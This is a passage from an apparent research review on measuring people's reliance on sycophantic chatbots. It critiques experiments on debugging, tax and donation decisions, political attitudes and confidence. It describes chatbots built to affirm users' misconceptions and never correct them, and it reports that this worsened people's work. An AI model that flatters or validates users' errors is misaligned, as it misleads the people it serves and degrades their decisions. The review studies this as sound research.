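Even if trust predicted reliance perfectly, it wouldn't measure whether people decide well. Verí (2026) makes this point about trust scales in general in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of ways to measure competent AI use. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, high trust and low trust led doctors to make different mistakes. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low,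 compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason counted only problems on which the participant and the AI initially disagreed. This rule would exclude almost every decision made with a chatbot like the one Ines used.

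## Measuring reliance when the chatbot already agrees with the user

When a person disagrees with an AI and then switches to its answer, the advice probably caused the switch. Researchers therefore have good reason to count only the questions on which the two disagree. But a sycophantic chatbot leaves few such questions, and the results from them can be badly misleading.

### The standard procedure

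In most experiments on AI advice, participants answer a question alone, see the advice and then give a final answer. Suppose Ines answers 100 yes-or-no questions about tax in this way. The chatbot agrees with her initial answer on 60 and contradicts it on 40. Of those 40, the chatbot is right on 25 and Ines on 15. She switches to the chatbot's answer 18 times, including 15 of the 25 times it is right. A researcher can calculate four measures from this, all of which Raees and Papangelis found in the experiments they reviewed:

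- The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. For Ines, it is (60 + 18) / 100, or 78%.
- The switch rate is the share of initial answers that she changes after seeing the advice, which is 18%.
- Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the chatbot is right. That is 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps the right answer when the chatbot is wrong. That is 12 out of 15, or 80%.

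Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 2023. Someone who always follows the chatbot scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only people who can tell good advice from bad score well on both.

For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

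If Ines starts at $2,000, the chatbot suggests $1,200 and she settles on $1,400, the weight is (1,400 − 2,000) / (1,200 − 2,000) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

### When the advice is the user's own answer

If the chatbot endorses Ines's figure of $2,000 and she keeps it, the weight of advice is 0/0. Dropping such cases discards most of the data from the sycophantic chatbot, while entering a 0 or a 1 assumes how much she relied on the chatbot. The measure can also mislead when the chatbot nearly agrees with her. If it says $1,990 and she lowers her figure to $1,950 for reasons of her own, the weight is 5, which wrongly suggests that the advice strongly influenced her.

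Changing the formula wouldn't help, because Ines's unchanged answer could have several explanations. She may have ignored the reply. She may have been about to look up the rule and decided she didn't need to. Or she may have had second thoughts and would have entered $1,200 if the chatbot had said nothing. She enters $2,000 in all three cases, although she relied on the chatbot in the last two.

Comparing two chatbots makes the problem worse. A second chatbot might agree with Ines on 95 of the same 100 questions and contradict her only on five where she was wrong and said she was unsure. The first chatbot also contradicted her on these five, and she switched on four of them. She felt more confident on the other 35 questions where it contradicted her, and switched on 14. If she reacts to each contradiction the same way with both chatbots, she switches on 80% of the second chatbot's contradictions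 but only 45% of the first's.

| | Agrees on 60 | Agrees on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 40 | 5 |
| Agreement fraction | 78% | 99% |
| Switch rate, all questions | 18% | 4% |
| Switch rate when contradicted | 45% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | Undefined |

Ines appears to rely more on the agreeable chatbot when reliance is measured by the agreement fraction, and less when it is measured by the overall switch rate. Her switch rate when contradicted rises from 45% to 80% with the agreeable chatbot only because it contradicts her when she is easy to persuade, so this comparison is less fair than it looks.

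With five contradictions, a single answer moves the rate by 20 percentage points. Recruiting 200 participants would supply 1,000 contradictions and give a precise estimate, but it would still be an estimate of how people react when they are unsure. To compare the chatbots on the same questions, a researcher could also send each participant's messages to the other chatbot, without showing anyone its replies, and analyze only the questions on which both chatbots contradict the user. In the example, the rate would then be 80% for both.

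The traditional way of scoring reliance also counts questions on which the chatbot agreed with the user, so every question gets a score, but it overstates the chatbot's influence. If Ines answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a chatbot endorses all her answers, this method records 80 cases of appropriate reliance and 20 of overreliance, even if she never reads a reply.

### Signs of reliance other than a changed answer

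Some people change their answer just because they are asked again. If 15% of participants do this without any advice, but only 5% do it after a chatbot has endorsed their answer, the endorsement kept about 10% of participants from changing their answer. This comparison detects reliance on agreement even if the chatbot never disagrees with anyone. However, it can't identify which individuals relied on the chatbot, and it needs a large sample because few people reconsider.

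Confidence ratings before and after the advice are more sensitive, but they are hard to judge because it is often reasonable to feel surer when someone agrees. Suppose Ines is 70% sure that she can deduct the full price, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees without having heard her answer. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should rise to (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 90%. If a chatbot would have agreed whatever she said, its agreement is no evidence, so she should stay at 70% and the whole 20-point rise would be a mistake. Confidence ratings also don't measure behavior, since Ines could feel surer and still call her accountant.

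In an experiment with tax questions, researchers can measure reliance more directly by offering participants a link to the relevant rule and recording who opens it before submitting an answer. If fewer people check after a sycophantic chatbot endorses their answer than after a neutral one does, they are probably relying on the endorsement. The comparison should include only questions on which both chatbots agreed with the user, since people also check because they were contradicted. Some participants may look up the rule on their phones without the experimenter knowing, and others won't open the link because they already know the rule.

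Experimenters can also have participants choose whether to get the chatbot's help before they see its advice. Ines could let the chatbot answer the next question for her, or spend some of her earnings on its advice. Because she chooses before knowing whether it agrees with her, researchers can observe her choice even if it does. But a chatbot that isn't told her opinion can't adapt its answer to it, so delegation mainly tests whether she considers it a good independent expert. If it is told her answer first and always agrees, its advice can't make her more accurate. Any payment then reflects either a mistaken belief about the advice's value or a wish for reassurance, and the payment alone isn't enough to tell which.

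Tasks with many parts leave more room for the chatbot and the user to disagree. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, in *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their value for survival, first alone and then after working with an AI assistant. When people's mistakes carried over into the assistant's replies, both its advice and their final performance got worse. An assistant may copy part of a ranking and change the rest, so a researcher can see which changes the person adopts. But different chatbots may change different items, which again makes reliance hard to compare between them.

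When a chatbot usually agrees with the user, researchers can measure reliance with probe trials, which are test questions on which every group receives the same scripted advice. If the advice contradicts a participant's initial answer and she switches to the advised one, that is evidence of reliance, whichever chatbot she used before. But a chatbot that suddenly objects after agreeing with everything may seem out of character, and participants may react to the surprise.

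### Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment

When a task takes many steps, an experimenter can look for reliance in the work itself. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Every student used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairings.

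Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each message and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed and never to correct them. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no such instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions on the list.

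The researchers wanted the chatbots to differ only when a student was mistaken, and they tested this with a language-model judge before the experiment. On 80 questions that contained a misconception, the judge rated the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating in 90% of comparisons and the low-sycophancy one more accurate in 68%. On 80 open-ended questions, its ratings showed no significant difference in either respect. The chatbots also scored about equally on general computer science questions (82% and 80% at college level, 95% and 96% at high-school level). But on a small sample of the open-ended questions, a human rater found the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 63% of the time and the low-sycophancy one 3% of the time.

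Bo and colleagues then divided each session into stretches of work with a single goal and sorted these into five categories:

| Category | What the student did |
|---|---|
| Overreliance | Followed wrong advice and made a wrong change to the code |
| Under-reliance | Ignored correct advice that would have helped |
| Appropriate reliance on the chatbot | Followed correct advice |
| Appropriate self-reliance | Ignored wrong or irrelevant advice |
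| Conceptual | Asked for an explanation and changed no code |

Overreliance made up 47.4% of the work with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% with the low-sycophancy one. The paper's summary describes these as shares of interactions, but the analysis uses the fraction of time each student spent in each category. Either way, the denominator is the whole session, including the parts in which the student stated no misconception. The reported test result (z = 3.53) is about what one would get by treating the two percentages as yes-or-no answers from two separate groups of 24 people. The same students used both chatbots, so a paired test on the time shares would suit the data better.

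Students stated misconceptions about equally often to both chatbots, and they followed the advice, rightly or wrongly, in a similar share of stretches. The main difference was that the sycophantic chatbot gave worse advice, so the large gap in overreliance doesn't mean that students were more willing to follow that chatbot. To measure willingness to follow bad advice, a researcher would have to calculate how often students followed the advice in only those stretches where it was wrong.

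The definition of overreliance also makes this result more likely. The signs of overreliance in the paper's methods are a misconceived question, a reply that confirms the misconception and an inappropriate action. A chatbot that seldom confirms misconceptions can therefore seldom produce a case of overreliance.

Work traces reveal behavior that a final answer would hide. One student put a mistaken idea to the high-sycophancy chatbot, received irrelevant code for it and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Although the chatbot had agreed with the student, the reliance is visible because the student was using the chatbot's code. We still can't tell whether the student would have pursued the same idea without the chatbot's agreement.

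The quality of the repaired programs doesn't depend on raters' judgments. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. They set the original program's score at 0% and the score of a version with every planted mistake fixed at 100%. Students improved their programs by 49.3% on average with the low-sycophancy chatbot and by 4.8% with the high-sycophancy one (p = .003). The 4.8% improvement isn't significantly different from zero, and results varied so much (a standard deviation of 63 points) that some students must have made their programs worse.

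Students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The low-sycophancy chatbot moved their confidence toward the correct answers, especially where they were initially wrong, while the high-sycophancy chatbot produced no significant change. The number of statements on which students leaned toward the correct answer didn't differ significantly between the chatbots.

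Despite this, students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Five of the eight ratings showed no significant difference, although 24 students is a small sample for showing that two ratings are equal. The other three favored the low-sycophancy chatbot. Students said it had helped them consider alternatives, their program had improved more and they had been more engaged. They were therefore at least somewhat aware that one session had gone better.

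In the interviews, 17 of the 24 students (71%) mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Bo and colleagues report this as 71% noticing no difference between the chatbots, but five of the 17 had noticed some other difference, such as tone or depth of explanation, so only 12 students (50%) noticed none. Some students blamed themselves for what the chatbot did. One thought the session with the high-sycophancy chatbot had gone worse because their own questions were uninformed.

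### Blinding and realism

Coders must use judgment to classify work traces, and those in Bo and colleagues' study had reason to expect a particular result. The first author designed the experiment, built the chatbots, ran the sessions and then coded them with a colleague who had watched two sessions. The paper doesn't report any attempt to hide from the coders which chatbot a student had used. The two coders agreed reasonably well on the reliance categories (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but coders who expect the same result can be biased in the same way and still agree.

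Hiding the condition completely from coders would be difficult because they could recognize it from replies that affirm everything. A researcher could instead split the work between two coders. One would see only the student's code before and after each change and judge whether the change was an improvement. The other would read the advice with the affirming phrases removed and judge whether it was correct. A computer could then combine the two judgments into a reliance category. The F1 scores in Bo and colleagues' experiment make it unlikely that the coders imagined the whole effect, but the scores can't confirm that 47.4% is the right size.

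The set-up also probably made the difference between the chatbots larger than it would be in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their hypotheses to the chatbot because, in pilot sessions, the two chatbots had behaved alike when given open-ended requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". The list of misconceptions also made the low-sycophancy chatbot correct students more than a normal chatbot would. Someone who asks a standard chatbot an open-ended question would therefore encounter less sycophancy than students using the high-sycophancy chatbot and less correction than those using the low-sycophancy one.

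### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Ines had an answer before she talked to her chatbot, but she wasn't ready to commit to it. After the chatbot agreed with her, she kept the same answer and no longer hesitated. An experiment that lets people decline to answer could detect this change, even though the weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the initial answer.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments of this kind with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to AI advice. The researchers chose questions and a model for which the advice was nearly always wrong. In three of the studies, some participants also earned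 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows the share of questions participants declined.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (live AI, on request) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (prerecorded advice, on request) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (also asked for confidence) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
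| Study 3 (reminder of the stakes at each question) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 (advice appeared automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, yet in Study 2 their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without AI. Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, it reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. But by the reported averages, people in that study with money at stake lost about 36 cents over the six questions if they had AI and about 3 cents if they didn't.

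Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. Judged by the results, it wasn't sensible, but participants had no obvious way of knowing how bad this AI was. The researchers found that several leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to such models might reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments are strong evidence that people rely on AI when they are uncertain, but weaker evidence that doing so was unreasonable given what they knew.

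The AI in these experiments was also mistaken rather than sycophantic, since it answered a question about a film without being told what the participant thought. The researchers contrast their results with research on human advisers, in which people typically move only about a third of the way toward the advice (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). But these experiments can't produce a comparable figure, because calculating a weight of advice requires participants' initial answers, which the researchers didn't record.

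An experimenter could adapt the method to sycophancy by first asking participants privately for their best guess and whether they would submit it or decline. Participants would then tell the chatbot their guess, receive either an endorsement or a balanced reply that doesn't settle the question, and decide again. Suppose 40 of 100 people in each group decline at first, and 35 still decline after the balanced reply but only 10 after the endorsement. The endorsement has then led about 25 more people than the balanced reply to submit a guess they already had. If the experimenter chooses questions on which most guesses are wrong, this is overreliance, measured without the chatbot contradicting anyone.

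Asking people how confident they are could distort how often they decline to answer. In the groups with no AI and no money at stake, people declined 17% of the questions in Study 2, which asked for their confidence after each question, and 32% in Study 3, which didn't. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged people to guess. An experimenter who wants both measures could ask a random half of the participants for their confidence and check whether the other half declines more often.

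## Measuring effects on judgments and decisions

Relying on a chatbot isn't harmful in itself. If Ines had accepted a correct figure of $1,200, she would have relied on the chatbot and filed a better tax return. To find out whether sycophancy leads people to make worse decisions, researchers have to measure the judgments and decisions themselves. They can do this in several ways, some much closer to a real decision than others.

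### From attitudes to accurate decisions

The table ranks six outcomes, starting with the one furthest from a real decision.

| Outcome | What Ines might say or do | What a difference between groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Agrees that freelancers should be able to deduct equipment in full | The conversation changed people's opinions |
| Confidence | Says she is 90% sure that $2,000 is right | It changed how sure people feel, with or without good reason |
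| Intention | Says she will call her accountant | It changed people's plans, which they may not carry out |
| Hypothetical choice | Says which figure she would enter if this were her tax return | It changed what people choose when nothing depends on it |
| Paid choice | Spends $5 of her earnings on an accountant's opinion, or keeps the money | It changed what people do when they bear the cost |
| Accuracy | Enters a figure that the researcher checks against the tax rule | It made decisions better or worse |

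A result in one row doesn't establish a result in the rows below it. In Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, although only 5.9% of them found the rule. Intentions are closer to behavior, but Cheng and colleagues showed only that people became less willing to apologize, not that they apologized less.

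Hypothetical choices let researchers ask about decisions that are too expensive to stage, such as which car to lease. But people may claim to be more generous or more patient than they would be with their own money. In the experiments reported in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), participants rated their warmth toward the opposing party's supporters from 0 to 100. In one, they also chose between three minutes of conversation with a real supporter of that party and three minutes of reflecting on death, and then had to do what they had chosen. In another, the researchers varied the length of the reflection exercise to find the point at which people were indifferent, which let them measure the strength of the preference in minutes. An experimenter could similarly measure how many minutes of dull work Ines would do to have an accountant check the chatbot's answer.

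Whether a task involves money is separate from whether its answers can be scored for accuracy. Someone who divides money between herself and a charity makes a real choice, but that choice has no correct answer. An unpaid quiz has correct answers, but participants may not try very hard. Paid tasks with known answers have both advantages, although the stakes are usually only a few dollars.

### Political attitudes and certainty

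The political experiments by Rathje and colleagues mostly measured outcomes near the top of this table. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three designs:

- In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot had no special instructions, validated their views or challenged them. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs.
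- In the second, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5.
- In the third, 1,183 people used GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers dropped the chatbot without instructions and had the validating and challenging chatbots either present facts or avoid them.

The conversation about pets is a useful control because people still chat with an AI but are given no reason to reconsider gun control. Tech Policy Press reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 compared with the control conversation. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

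Participants enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more than the disagreeable one. They saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Users' ratings of a chatbot's bias may therefore mainly reflect whether it disagreed with them. People who talked with the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

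In the third experiment, people's attitudes were more extreme after a sycophantic chatbot gave them facts than after a disagreeable one did. When neither chatbot gave facts, extremity didn't differ between the two. This suggests that one-sided information affects attitudes more than validation does. But the disagreeable chatbot also gave facts, presumably for the other side, so the comparison can't show how much each chatbot contributed to the difference.

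These results don't show that anyone made worse decisions. A person can have good reasons for becoming more certain about gun control, and a shift of 2.68 points may not change her vote. The work was still a preprint in January 2026, according to Hedrih, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* still cites its first version in November.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In a much larger study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Participants could earn or lose money through their choices in 24 of the tasks, and seven of these had a correct answer. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier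 study, so they couldn't pick ones that were likely to produce the result they expected.

For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger a small or substantial amount. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, or to talk with either a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Every participant experienced all three conditions in different tasks. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes and began with a suggested message telling the chatbot which way the participant was leaning.

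Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had the same friendly instructions. The more sycophantic one had one extra sentence telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and the reasons for it. The default chatbot was already sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra sentence, this rose to 77%.

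Conlon and Schwardmann define polarization as the average choice of people who were leaning up minus the average choice of people who were leaning down. Suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean toward generosity send the stranger $1.90 on average, while the others send $0.60. The gap is $1.30. If a conversation changes these averages to $1.80 and $0.70, the gap shrinks to $1.10, so polarization falls by $0.20. To combine tasks with different units, the researchers divide each choice by the standard deviation (SD) of choices in the group without a chatbot. They then estimate this equation:

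choice = α + β₀ × up + β₁ × chat × up + β₂ × chat × down

Here "up" is 1 for people who were leaning up and 0 for everyone else, and "down" and "chat" are coded the same way. The change in polarization is β₁ − β₂. In the example, β₁ is −0.10 and β₂ is +0.10 before conversion to standard deviations, so the change is −0.20.

Unlike the weight of advice, this measure works even if the chatbot agrees with everyone. It can show that agreement pushed people further in the direction they already favored. But a smaller gap doesn't mean better decisions, because people who were leaning the right way may have moved away from the best answer.

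The table shows, in standard deviations, how each chatbot changed the results compared with no chatbot. To measure confidence, the researchers asked how sure participants were that the right decision lay above a threshold, such as sending more than $1.50. "Certainty" is how sure they were that their own choice was about right.

| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
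| Choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Polarization of choices | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| Polarization of confidence | −0.072 | +0.120 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a right answer | −0.122 | −0.097 |
| Certainty, tasks with a right answer | +0.155 | +0.170 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.127 | +0.196 |

The default chatbot moved choices away from people's initial leanings and made their answers more accurate. Most people still ended up on the side they had started on, since the default chatbot only reduced the gap from 1.03 SD without a chatbot to 0.81 SD. However, 82.3% of 249 surveyed experts predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart.

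The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on polarization of choices compared with no chatbot. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to +0.04 SD, which rules out much polarization on average. But this chatbot did polarize people's confidence. A researcher who had measured only confidence might have concluded that people were being misled, when their choices were about the same as they would have been without a conversation.

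Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the default chatbot's effect to the information it gave. Someone leaning one way has probably already thought of reasons for it, so a few considerations on the other side can matter more than many on the side they favor. For example, one participant leaned toward contributing little to a shared fund. The default chatbot said that holding back was tempting but that everyone would end up with less if they all did it, and it suggested a moderate contribution. The participant put in $1.61 out of $3. The more sycophantic chatbot told another participant with the same leaning that past experience was a valuable guide, and that participant contributed nothing. These are only two conversations, but across tasks the chatbots reduced polarization less when a larger share of their arguments supported the user. Flattery was the weakest predictor of the effect, which fits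 the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts, rather than validation, made attitudes more extreme.

### What happens without the control group

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between people leaning up and people leaning down was 1.03 SD in the control group, 1.00 SD with the more sycophantic chatbot and 0.81 SD with the default chatbot. The control group shows that users of the more sycophantic chatbot mostly stayed where they would have been anyway. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only the two chatbots, it would have been natural to report that sycophancy polarizes decisions, because the difference between the chatbots was highly significant.

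Adding sycophancy did, however, remove the default chatbot's effect on choices. If that effect is beneficial, a company that made its chatbot this sycophantic would deprive its users of the benefit. But a less helpful chatbot doesn't necessarily leave its users worse off than having no chatbot. The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues also leaves open whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than none. Students repaired programs much better with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions than with one that affirmed them, but nobody worked without a chatbot.

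The accuracy results are less clear than the polarization results. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the default chatbot still reduced errors by 0.122 SD, but the more sycophantic one did so by only 0.043 SD, which isn't significantly different from zero. The difference between the two chatbots isn't conventionally significant in either analysis (p = .54 and p = .09). So the experiment shows that the default chatbot helped people answer more accurately, but not that extra sycophancy made them less accurate.

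For tasks without a right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann treat greater certainty as a sign that people decided better. This inference is weak, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the default one did and would therefore count as the better adviser. It seems safer to conclude that people felt surer after both conversations, and to leave open whether their greater certainty was justified.

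There are other reasons to be careful about the headline figure of −0.216:

- Three tasks offered only two options. Someone who leans toward one of them can only keep it or switch, so even random switching would shrink the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' certainty about the best option, the effect fell to −0.141 SD, which is still statistically significant.
- People who chatted spent about three extra minutes on the decision. Conversations with both chatbots were equally long, so time alone can't explain why their effects differed. But longer thought might have reduced polarization in both groups, with extra sycophancy canceling this out in one of them. A control group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons would help to settle this.
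- In the eight tasks with a moral element, the estimated effect was only −0.07 SD, with a confidence interval from about −0.21 to +0.07. It didn't differ significantly from the effect in other tasks, but it may also have been zero. None of the tasks involved a quarrel with someone the participant knew.

The effect of the more sycophantic chatbot, −0.033 on average, also differed between models. With GPT-4o, the more sycophantic version still reduced polarization by 0.118 SD. With GPT-5.2, it increased polarization by 0.054 SD, which isn't significantly different from zero. The same extra sentence can evidently affect models differently, so an experimenter who uses only one model should be cautious about generalizing.

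### Why extra sycophancy was unpopular

After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful and how enjoyable it had been. They then chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants.

Extra sycophancy slightly lowered all three measures. Usefulness fell by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03, and the share of people who chose the same chatbot fell by 1.5 percentage points from about 65%, though this drop in share is only marginally significant (p < .10). For comparison, using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised usefulness by 0.18 points, enjoyment by 0.12 and the share choosing the same chatbot by 5.3 percentage points. Participants seem to have cared more about which model they got than about how sycophantic it was.

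Other researchers have found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots:

| Experiment | Topic | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Did people favor the sycophantic chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A disagreeable chatbot | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | The user's own conflict | A chatbot that condemned the user's actions | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | Yes |
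| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Policy questions | A default chatbot | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | A default chatbot | Slightly less |

The comparison condition could explain much of this disagreement. People favored sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged them or had their validating language removed, but not over default ones. These results are compatible if default chatbots already provide about as much validation as users want.

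This explanation helps explain why extra sycophancy didn't raise approval, but not why it lowered approval. The drop may be due to how sycophantic the chatbot was. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models, all of which were less sycophantic than their more sycophantic chatbot. Their default chatbot was fairly typical, though more sycophantic than about 65% of those models. If people most like chatbots that are about as sycophantic as current products, as the researchers suggest, the more sycophantic chatbot may have slightly exceeded that level.

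The task could also matter. Someone who has to estimate a tax bill for a bonus needs information, and a chatbot that mostly encourages her wastes her time. Someone who has quarreled with a friend may want comfort, which Ibrahim and colleagues found sycophantic chatbots provide immediately. Before deciding, participants in the economic experiment could say whether they preferred an AI conversation about the current task or a later one. They asked for help more often with complex tasks and those with a right answer, and less often with moral ones. This suggests that many wanted information, although it doesn't show that they would have welcomed flattery on other tasks.

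The published experiments can't separate these explanations because they differed in task, degree of sycophancy and comparison condition all at once. An experimenter could give everyone a paid tax question and a personal dilemma, and randomly assign a neutral, default or more sycophantic chatbot for each task. If the comparison condition explains the disagreement, people should prefer the default chatbot to the neutral one on both tasks, but like the more sycophantic one little more than the default. If the task explains it, they should prefer the more sycophantic chatbot for the dilemma but not for the tax question.

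### Highly rated advice and similar donations

People can rate one adviser much higher than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize to donate to a malaria charity if they won. Participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discussed it with another participant, or made it without advice. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser they would have. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

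| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of adviser (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| How much the advice changed their mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | – |
| Confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in trustworthiness and convincingness are large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Participants also said the AI had changed their minds somewhat more, but neither their donations nor their confidence differed significantly between groups. This is a good reason not to treat self-reports of influence as evidence of influence.

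The advisers' suggestions may explain why the donations were similar. When advisers named an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it apparently adapted to what people were willing to consider. Testing the model without a user would have misrepresented the advice people received.

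The data from Maier and colleagues are less decisive than their title, which concludes that neither kind of advice changes behavior. People with AI advice donated £4.60 less than people without advice, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A fall of £10 would be a third of the average donation in the group without advice. The evidence that AI and human advice led to similar donations is somewhat stronger, partly because the researchers could adjust for what participants in those groups had planned to give.

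The experiment also can't isolate the effect of sycophancy. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, but it also wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons. Any of these could have raised its ratings. Only 64% of people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. Among those who did, the difference in how much participants said the advice had changed their minds was no longer significant.

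Average donations could also hide the effect that sycophancy is most likely to have. If a chatbot encourages generous people to give £10 more and an equal number of reluctant people to give £10 less, the average doesn't change. The polarization measure would detect this. Maier and colleagues asked both advice groups for an initial preference, so they could test whether initially generous and initially reluctant people ended up further apart after talking with the AI than after talking with a human. They couldn't make the same comparison with the group that had no advice, because they didn't ask its members for an initial preference.

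## Designs that show whether agreement miscalibrates trust

People often have to judge an adviser without learning the right answers. Suppose Ines knows how often her chatbot agreed with her on tax questions, but not which of its answers were correct. She can sensibly use agreement to judge its accuracy if it works out its answers independently, but agreement will mislead her if it copies hers. To show that agreement miscalibrates trust, an experimenter has to vary how often a chatbot agrees, know how often it is right, and see what people do when it contradicts them.

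### Why agreement passes for accuracy

Two people who are usually right will usually agree. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the relation for two judges who answer yes-or-no questions independently:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the judges' accuracies. The first term covers questions both get right, and the second covers those both get wrong. If Ines is right 70% of the time and the chatbot 80%, they agree on 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%, of questions. If she knew her own accuracy, she could solve the equation for the chatbot's accuracy and get 80%.

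Suppose instead that the chatbot repeats Ines's answer on a random half of the questions and works out the rest independently. It agrees with her on all of the first half and 62% of the second, or 81% overall. Its real accuracy is 75%, halfway between her 70% and the 80% it achieves when working independently. But if Ines assumes that it is always independent and solves the same equation, she gets an impossible accuracy of 128%. Even a perfect independent adviser would agree with her only 70% of the time, so a long run of agreement above that rate would be a sign that one of her assumptions is wrong.

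Ines probably won't notice, because people don't usually know how accurate they are. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, the copying chatbot will appear to be 89% accurate, which is plausible, and the independent one 65% accurate. She would rank them the same way if she simply treated the agreement rate as the accuracy (81% against 62%), so in both cases she prefers the less accurate chatbot.

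| | Independent | Copies half her answers | Copies all her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Ines | 62% | 81% | 100% |
| Real accuracy | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Apparent accuracy if she knows she is right 70% of the time | 80% | 128% | 175% |
| Apparent accuracy if she thinks she is right 90% of the time | 65% | 89% | 113% |
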